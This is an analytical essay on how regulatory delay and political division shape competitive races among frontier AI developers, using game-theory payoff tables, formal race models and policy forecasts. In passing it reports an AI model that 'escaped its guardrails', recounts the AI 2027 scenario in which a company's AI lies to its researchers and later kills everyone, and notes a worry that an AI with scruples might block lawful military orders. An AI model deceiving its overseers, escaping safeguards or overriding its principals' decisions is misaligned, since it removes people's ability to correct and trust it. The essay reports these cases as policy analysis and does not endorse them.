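# How regulatory delay and political division affect race dynamics among developers of transformative AI

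## Background: competing developers and governments that are slow to act

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Definitions vary slightly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) requires the change to be practically irreversible and to affect most important parts of life. The companies closest to building such systems are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Amazon are also in the field. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, has piloted risk assessments with all five. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

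A lead is the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, and it can be short. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to trade caution for speed because they benefit from arriving first or not falling behind. Caution means testing a model before release, securing it against theft and holding it back when the tests go badly, all of which takes time. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the panel gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a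 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) if companies and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate was 10% or lower, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks still exceeded 10%. These are averaged opinions that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes, but they suggest the panel thinks policy can reduce racing.

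The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race". They argue that AI competition has no finish line, because knowledge leaks and rivals soon catch up, and that talk of a race may help to create one when each country sees the other's spending as a threat. Developers can still face pressure to hurry even if much of this is true. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a perpetual contest creates this pressure as long as being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage, especially when the gaps between companies are small. The objection does weaken the claim that coming first would settle anything for good.

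The remedy usually proposed is a rule that limits all competing developers at once. Governments may be unsure what such a rule should require, divided over whether to have one, or slow to act. How much their delay matters depends on the kind of race the developers are in.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and speed. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

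| Prisoner's dilemma | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is cautious, developer A gets a payoff of 5 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 if both had been cautious. Askell and colleagues describe how companies might reach this outcome in steps. One company cuts its safety spending and moves up the expected ranking, the others cut theirs to recover their places, and all finish roughly where they started but with riskier systems.

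Promises do not help here, because A would gain by choosing speed even if it were certain that B would be cautious. A common rule can change the payoffs. If a government fines any developer 3 for choosing speed, going fast brings 2 instead of 5 against a cautious rival and −2 instead of 1 against a fast one, so caution becomes the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 2 would have this effect, but it has to apply to both developers. If only A is liable, A chooses caution and B gets 5 by going fast. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum level of safety for all of them.

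Winning a reckless race could instead be worth less than sharing a careful one, perhaps because the winner's own system might go disastrously wrong.

| Trust dilemma | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A prefers caution if B is cautious (4 against 3) and speed if B is fast (1 against 0). Both being cautious and both being fast are therefore the two equilibria, outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists also call this the assurance game or stag hunt. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) uses the standard term "coordination failure" for ending up in the worse equilibrium.

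In a trust dilemma, A needs enough confidence that B will be cautious. If A thinks this has probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from caution and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from speed, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. If shared caution were worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold would drop to one quarter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the more both sides have to lose from racing, the less reliable their checks on each other need to be. Inspections or outside audits might be enough, without any penalty. Even a law that bound only A could work if B could see A complying, since B's best reply to caution is caution. In a prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply is speed, so the same law would let B win the race.

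There is disagreement about which payoff table fits the real competition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a contest between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is a trust dilemma, because it would risk war, loss of control of the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They assume that governments understand these risks. A company that privately thinks disaster is unlikely may see a prisoner's dilemma, or a game with even less reason to cooperate. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who both skip safety earn 2 each per round, while two careful ones earn 1 each, so they share an interest in restraint only because the risk of ruin accumulates over the race. Over the whole race, two careful developers can expect 59 each, and two careless ones can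 expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, so the two strategies break even when the risk of ruin is about 13%. Developers who believed the risk was lower than that would not want a common safety rule, even if the public did.

### The first formal model and its successors

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal study of such races with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad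 as a disaster. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning but makes the win less valuable, so each team cuts until the two effects balance. More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so does adding teams. Surprisingly, information about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capability ranging from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% when everybody knows, because a leader that sees a close rival can choose only as much safety as its lead allows.

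Each team in that model chooses once and cannot observe its rivals and respond. Later models add time and observation. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, development takes many rounds. Teams share each round's market in proportion to their speed. Careful teams bear an extra cost, while careless teams risk being found out and losing that round's income. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, adds a detection lag, the time before one developer learns that a rival has stopped or sped up.

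### Kinds of delay and division

Regulatory delay is the time between the first serious argument for a rule and the day it binds developers. Delay can build up in three places, and developers face a different situation in each.

Before enactment there is no law, and developers can only guess at what it will contain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Congress can take "several years" to act, and that in that time AI might go from a toy to something as capable as a country of geniuses. Before application, the law's duties have not started, usually because legislators gave existing products or companies time to adapt. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to start later. Developers can use this time to prepare for the duties, or to release what they have before the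 duties start. Before enforcement, the duties apply but no authority can yet punish a breach. Under the same Act, duties on general-purpose models began a year before the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers. A developer that complies during this period bears costs that a rival can avoid by not complying, much like A in the prisoner's dilemma when only A is liable for the fine.

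Political division is disagreement between parties, between states, or between branches or levels of government that stops or weakens a common rule. It is one cause of regulatory delay, and it can also undo a rule already in force. Most of the examples here come from Arbel and Tokson and from Amodei.

| Division | Example |
|---|---|
| Between parties | Soon after taking office, President Trump, a Republican, rescinded the order of President Biden, a Democrat, that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. |
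| Between branches | A president sets AI policy by executive order while bills on the same subject wait in Congress. |
| Between national and state government | California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws for AI developers; industry groups backed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. |
| Between countries | Vice President Vance warned that a US pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. |

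The national and state governments disagree over federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides US state laws on the same matter. Preemption can give the country a common rule if Congress replaces the state laws with a national standard, but otherwise it leaves no rule on that matter.

### Two processes at different speeds

Regulatory delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3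 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot judge the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what the public, and legislators who rely on public reports, can learn about how fast developers are moving.

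Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a doubling implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has sped up about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

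Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI, whether observed or expected. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

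While METR was at work, Amodei publicly called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In both tables above, a developer that would gain if everyone slowed down still loses by slowing down alone, so his call need not be hypocritical, though critics may see it that way.

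Legislation moves at different speeds, so there is no single figure to compare with METR's. California's SB 53, a transparency law, went from bill to binding duty in about a year. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and Amodei's "several years" for Congress covers only enactment. If we assume three years from bill to binding duty, a developer progressing at twice the old pace would make what used to be six years' worth of progress before the duty applied. At 1.4 times the old pace, the figure is a little over four years, and at 1.1 times, the acceleration hardly adds to the problem.

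Speed may also change how developers compete. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress makes a race more like a single encounter than a repeated one. Companies that expect to keep competing can reward each other's caution and punish each other's haste. If the decisive stage of development ends before a law takes effect, they may have had few chances to do either.

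## Would an uncertain or divided government let the race proceed, and should it wait?

A government can intervene in the race even if its legislature is slow, because a president can act without a new law and an accident can make Congress act faster. It may also choose not to intervene. Most of the writing on this question concerns the United States. It includes one argument that the government would let the race continue and another that it would intervene, and events could refute any of the premises on either side.

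### Why governments might let the race run

Fear of a rival country can lead a government to refuse a rule even when it believes the technology is dangerous. In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, the White House knows by August 2027 that AI is unpopular, and the president wonders whether the systems are on America's side. Officials carry on because they expect to lose catastrophically to China if they don't. China, which is behind, would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The American officials are treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that saw it as a trust dilemma might respond to the same fear by looking for ways to check on each other.

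A bill can also fail at many stages. In the United States it normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, sixty of the hundred senators to end debate, and the president's signature, and it may then have to survive a challenge in court. If a bill had, say, a 70% chance at each of these five stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In practice the stages are linked, and an emergency can get a bill through several at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, recalls in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that almost nobody took Covid seriously in late February 2020. Within weeks, Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

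Legislators who agree that AI is a problem often have different problems in mind. An article on Representative Min's website, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable. One member asked about pornographic images made in someone's likeness, another worried that an AI system with moral scruples might stop American forces from taking lethal action, and a third raised energy use and the war with Iran. Scholars are divided too. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, distinguish people who would leave AI to existing law and the market, forbid development until companies prove it safe, or predict the harms and legislate ahead of them. A majority that wants to act on AI could split among these approaches and pass none of them.

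Companies can use their influence to delay a rule. In *AI 2027*, the president considers nationalizing the leading company, and industry advisers talk him out of it by warning that he would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". But companies' interests differ, and later in the scenario the trailing companies ask for immediate regulation to slow the leader. They fail because the leader has the president's support. A company may also shape a rule without opposing it, by offering a draft early. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A White House order and a bipartisan draft bill appeared at about the same time.

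Finally, a legislature that is willing to act may act late. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping but became mostly obsolete, because of the personal computer, almost as soon as Congress passed it. They add that institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. The pacing problem is a reason to expect delay, but it does not show that a government would willingly let the race continue.

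### Why governments might step in

Visible harm can create support for a rule, especially if somebody has already drafted one. After OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a model had, in Representative Ted Lieu's words, "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", Lieu called for urgent legislation. According to a news report on Lieu's official website, Senator Mark Warner had already proposed requiring companies with the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency for testing before release, and he then cited the incident as proof that such testing was necessary.

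Public opinion constrains the race less than it appears to, because a government can respond to it without limiting AI. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, 60% of Americans disapprove of the leading company and 25% approve. The White House responds in a familiar way, by offering job training and unemployment insurance, and keeps racing.

Security agencies' interest in AI has already changed American policy. At the start of his second term, President Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, and three days later he issued one that effectively ended safety-testing requirements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the administration had turned back toward testing by May 2026. The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at developing ways to exploit software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's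 plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described this as regulation "sort of", since the White House had only asked Anthropic not to go ahead. In early June Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models, according to an opening statement in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

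An administration hostile to regulation changed course in less than a year and a half. But the request to Anthropic concerned who could use a finished model, and did not stop the company or any rival from training the next one.

A president who wanted to do more might not need Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its direct control, and suggests that existing legal authority may allow this. One possible source of that authority is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can direct private industry for national defence. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to use the Act to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to the leader, whose share of the world's AI computing power would rise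 from 20% to 50%. A government could therefore intervene without slowing development, since this plan would end much of the competition among American companies but speed up the contest with China.

Governments may also be able to intervene late, because frontier developers depend on specialized chips and large data centers. The scenario's officials observe that major data centers are hard to miss, and they agree with the leading company on an emergency shutdown system. Late intervention works less well once a model has leaked, because closing a data center would not recover the stolen copy. In the same scenario, Chinese agents copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, in under two hours.

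The following observations would count against the premises.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fear of a rival prevents a rule | The United States or China accepts a binding limit before the other does |
| Bills have too many places to fail | Congress passes a binding law on frontier developers within one two-year term |
| Nobody agrees on a remedy | Competing bills converge on one main duty, such as testing before release |
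| Industry can block a rule | A rule passes over the united opposition of the leading companies |
| AI moves faster than law | An agency updates its requirements as quickly as new models appear |
| Visible harm brings action | A serious accident produces hearings but no new duty a year later |
| Public opinion brings action | Voters say they want limits and re-elect legislators who oppose them |
| Security agencies want control | Agencies buy the best models and ask for nothing except early access |
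| Existing powers are enough | A court blocks their use, or an alarmed president still declines to use them |
| Control can come late | A developer trains a frontier model on scattered or older hardware |

The events of spring 2026 count against a simple version of either argument. The government intervened quickly, but by request and at the point of release, which left competition in development largely unchanged.

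### What forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to be late and clumsy, as they had been with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for early research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, perhaps through contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation might change every week. The project's purposes would include keeping model weights from spies and beating authoritarian rivals. A lead over those rivals would leave time for safety work, and he doubted that competing companies could arrange that time among themselves.

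He presented this mainly as a prediction. As of December 2026, the leading American companies are still separate and competing, but the period he named has not ended.

*AI 2027* is less confident that the government would take over. In its scenario, the president receives a memo in February 2027 with options up to full nationalization, chooses to add security requirements to a defence contract, and acts too late to prevent the theft of the model. Later that year, researchers find that the leading company's AI has been lying to them. Company executives and senior defence officials then make the decisive choice of whether to slow down, which, according to the summary, would lose them a lot of power. In one ending they race on and the AI kills everyone. In the other, the government combines the leading projects and brings in outside researchers. Congress has no important part in either decision.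 The scenario's main political events are still to come, and *AI 2027* warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic because the AI industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It forecast that national security concerns would push the government to take control one step at a time. This forecast fits events best so far, though it is also the easiest of the three to satisfy.

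In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters gave an average probability of 28% that a project led by the US government would build or acquire a specified level of advanced AI, and subject-matter experts gave 40%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, and gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project. With an interval that wide, companies and legislators could not safely assume that the government would take over or that it wouldn't.

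### Restricting early and relaxing later

Even a government able to act might prefer to wait until it knows whether the danger is real. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this problem. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

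Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that it is. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so every quiet year is mildly good news, and μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Let η be the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare lets a sector adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck).

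The loss includes the output the old technology would have produced and the lasting damage from the new one. As μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% initial chance that the new technology will lead to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, complete adoption should take about 40 years. Under their formula, the planner would have 3% of sectors using the new technology after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40, so adoption is very slow for the first two decades and then speeds up.

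If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should be slower, with only 30% of sectors switching in the first 40 years and the whole process taking almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a delay of a few years matters little. The result depends on the damage being large, because where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

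In the model, private firms switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. The government could correct this by taxing use at a separate rate for each sector. A uniform tax would delay every sector but could not change the order in which they switch, and that order may be wrong. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. The government can improve on having no rule by temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors and leaving the others free.

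In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner restricts a technology most at the start, when it knows least, and relaxes the restrictions as evidence comes in. People who favour waiting usually want the reverse, with the government holding off on rules until it knows more. But the model describes the spread of a technology through an economy, while frontier developers also compete in training systems that they may not release. The model also has no rival country and assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if learning requires use, there is a case for early experiments in a few sectors.

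In a working paper on learning about harms, the economist Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability avoids banning something harmless. But it deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay, and this is the kind of damage most at issue in debates about transformative AI.

### When a rule helps and when it holds back innovation

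In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues approached the question through competition between developers and found that a safety rule can raise or lower developers' average payoff, depending on how risky carelessness is and how much it speeds up development.

Take a short race in which the final prize, *B*, matters far more than income along the way. Careful developers need *W* rounds to finish. Careless ones work *s* times as fast, but lose everything with probability *p*. Two careful developers share the prize, and each earns *B*/2*W* per round. Two careless ones finish sooner, and each can expect (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Mutual caution is therefore better for both when

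*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That does not mean developers will choose it. In the model they copy whoever does better, and a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Caution spreads only if it does better on average against an equal mix of careful and careless rivals, which requires

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers gain from taking the risk, and a rule enforcing caution would hold back useful innovation. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make developers careful without a rule. Between the two, regulation helps because carelessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were careful. With more than two developers, this middle range extends upwards, and there is no longer a range in which developers become careful without a rule.

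The advice changes in a long race, where income from each round matters more than the final prize. Careful behaviour can then spread even when the risk is so low that developers would collectively gain from moving faster. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should then encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. A government that mistook a long race for a short one could therefore make things worse with an otherwise well-designed rule.

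However, a government would have to know *p*, *s* and the length of the race, and people disagree about all three. Han and colleagues also measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers, and even in the version of their model where a disaster spreads, it spreads only among participants in the race. If much of the harm fell on the public, a rule would become worthwhile at a risk below 33%.

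The structure of the industry may also matter. In the original model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Carelessness became much less common in almost all conditions, and the need for rules shrank. They suggest that a government could concentrate on a well-connected minority and let its behaviour spread. Frontier AI has an obvious minority of this kind, but those companies also have the most to gain from winning.

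### What a year of waiting costs

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. If it is, the monthly hazard, meaning the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet, is 1%. Everyone will learn whether the danger is real after 12 months. The government can immediately impose or repeal a rule that removes the hazard completely.

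If the danger is real, the chance of a catastrophe during the year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. Multiplying this by the 30% chance that the danger is real gives an expected loss from waiting of 3.4% of whatever is at stake. A rule adopted now would run for 12 months before the government learned whether the danger was real, so it is worth adopting if it costs less than 3.4% ÷ 12, or about 0.28% of the stake per month. If the stake were worth $100 trillion, that limit would be about $280 billion a month, so a government could justify quite an expensive rule on these assumptions.

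A race affects whether a government should wait, because developers test less and release sooner, which raises the hazard. A race can also make a rule less effective if some competitors are beyond the rule's reach.

| Situation | Risk removed by acting now | Highest monthly cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1% a month | 3.4% | 0.28% |
| Race doubles the hazard to 2% | 6.5% | 0.54% |
| Hazard starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 points each month | 6.8% | 0.56% |
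| Hazard of 1%, but the rule removes only half of it | 1.7% | 0.14% |
| Race doubles the hazard, and the rule removes only half | 3.1% | 0.25% |

Doubling the hazard nearly doubles the maximum a government should be willing to give up for a common rule. If rivals abroad carry on and the rule removes only half the danger, that maximum falls to slightly below its original level. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-run risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research.

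The example favors waiting because it assumes that people learn the truth after a year. If they learned only from the absence of a catastrophe, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without one would lower the 30% estimate to about 28%. A government that waits without testing models or inspecting companies will learn little.

The calculation favors early action because it assumes that a mistaken rule disappears at once. Winter and Bullock argue that regulation is harder to undo than people expect. If repeal took two years, a rule against a danger that turned out not to be real would last 36 months instead of 12, and the monthly cost worth paying in the first row would drop from 0.28% to 0.12%.

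If the government waits 12 months to learn whether the danger is real and then needs two years to pass a rule, a real danger goes unchecked for 36 months and the expected loss is 9.1%. If it starts drafting now and drops the bill at month 12 should the danger prove unreal, a rule against a real danger begins in month 24, which lowers the expected loss by 2.7 percentage points. The drawbacks are a year of possibly wasted drafting and, if the danger is real, an extra year under the rule.

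This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. They would have governments avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to make good ones, since recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) puts whistleblower protection, reporting requirements and transparency mandates first. Bullock concedes that a libertarian might see this as giving the government a tool and trusting it not to imagine problems to use it on. Supporters of strict regulation worry instead that preparation will replace action. Their worry is the more pressing of the two when Congress is divided, because members would still have to agree that the danger was real before they used what they had prepared.

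## Two companies that would each stop if the other did: a model of a race without a regulator

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two frontier AI developers publicly discussed slowing down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects powerful AI sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that a mutual slowdown with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported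 that Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in.

Near the end of the session, the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for AI to take longer, and one of the two men gave a much-quoted reply: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer and *Racing to Ruin* attribute this to Amodei. The Forum's transcript and a separate one by Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, attribute it to Hassabis and are more likely to be right. Both men had already said they would like more time.

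By July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was also saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Statements like these are easy to make, even for a company that only wants its rivals to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how far two companies that meant them would go if no government stepped in.

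### When a company stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies start with equal technology and develop it at the same fixed speed until each chooses to stop. Neither can restart, so a company's level of technology is the number of years it has spent in the race. Its yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard depends only on the technology of whichever company is ahead, and it never falls as that technology advances. Because the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it, the hazard drops to zero once both companies stop. Companies that stop keep earning from what they have built. Both know the hazard, and in the simplest version of the model each sees immediately when the other stops.

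Suppose one company has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for a short time *dt*. Let π be its yearly profit, *x* its technology and λ the hazard. Continuing raises all its later profits by the proportion (∂π/∂*x*)/π × *dt*, but it loses all of them with probability λ*dt*. It should therefore stop once

(∂π/∂*x*)/π ≤ λ.

A company stops when the proportional gain from scaling has fallen to the level of the hazard. The discount rate does not affect this condition because the gain and the hazard apply to the same future profits.

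The upper bound on how far the technology goes is the date when two companies that are still level first meet this condition. If company A stops then, B sees this, decides that continuing alone is not worth the risk, and stops too, which ends the race. A would do worse by continuing, even if B's technology stayed where it was, so no equilibrium goes past this date. A company would also stop at this date if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

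The lower bound comes from applying the same condition to a company whose rival never advanced. In the model, a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from scaling, and may increase it. The last company to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a company whose rival never advanced. The race could end earlier only if both companies stopped at the same moment, but then either would do better by waiting a little and continuing alone.

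Before the upper bound, each company wants to continue even if the other has stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma. After it, each wants to stop if the other does too, as in the trust dilemma. So people who disagree about which game AI companies are playing may be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology already is.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the companies divide a fixed prize each year. If their technology levels are *x* and *y*, the first company's share is

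e^(0.2*x*) / (e^(0.2*x*) + e^(0.2*y*)).

This is a logit share with a sensitivity of 0.2 per year of lead, so a company one year ahead gets 55% of the prize and a company five years ahead gets 73%. The hazard in this model is 0.02 times the number of years elapsed, so it reaches 10% a year in year 5.

With this formula, the proportional gain from scaling is 0.2 times the rival's share. When the companies are level, the gain is 0.1, and the hazard, 0.02*t*, reaches 0.1 in year 5, which is the upper bound. If the rival had stayed at zero, the gain after *t* years would be 0.2/(e^(0.2*t*) + 1). The hazard equals this gain at about year 3.4, which is the lower bound.

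With these numbers, both companies keep going until year 5. If one stopped in year 3, the other would continue alone until about year 4.3, and the company that stopped early would get 43% of the prize and face another 16 months of danger. Waiting is better than stopping then or at any other date before year 5.

The chance of a disaster by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*²), which is 22% by year 5. Each company has half the prize in year 5, as it did at the start, so both would have been better off if neither had begun.

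Assuming a fixed prize exaggerates the waste, since better AI also creates new business. The table adds a case in which each company's income also grows by 5% for every year of progress in its own technology.

| | Fixed prize | Growing income |
|---|---|---|
| Best stopping date for the two together | Year 0 | Year 2.5 |
| Lower bound | Year 3.4 | Year 5.1 |
| Upper bound | Year 5 | Year 7.5 |
| Chance of disaster by the best joint date | 0% | 6% |
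| Chance of disaster by the upper bound | 22% | 43% |

In both columns, the upper bound is five years later than the date the companies would choose together. A higher hazard makes both bounds earlier, and fiercer competition for market share makes the upper bound later. The form of competition also matters. When AI lowers costs and companies compete on how much they produce, a larger market makes them stop earlier, because their margins are already wide and further cost cuts add proportionally less.

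### When a stop takes time to notice

An AI company cannot tell immediately that its rival has stopped. In the next version of the model, a company learns of its rival's stop after a random lag. During the lag, the rival keeps developing, so the company that stopped loses ground and the hazard continues. Each company would therefore prefer to stop second.

If a rival would keep racing for long enough before noticing that a company had stopped, the company never gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain, though there can also be an equilibrium in which both stop. The example in *Racing to Ruin*, read in yearly rates, has a hazard of 1, so a disaster arrives after one year on average. A company's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. At these rates, racing forever is an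 equilibrium only if the mean lag before noticing is longer than 15 years. With gentler rates (a hazard of 10% a year, a gain of 8% and a loss of 4%), the limit is 7.5 years. Two companies that are each sure the other will act sensibly therefore need very little monitoring to avoid the worst outcome.

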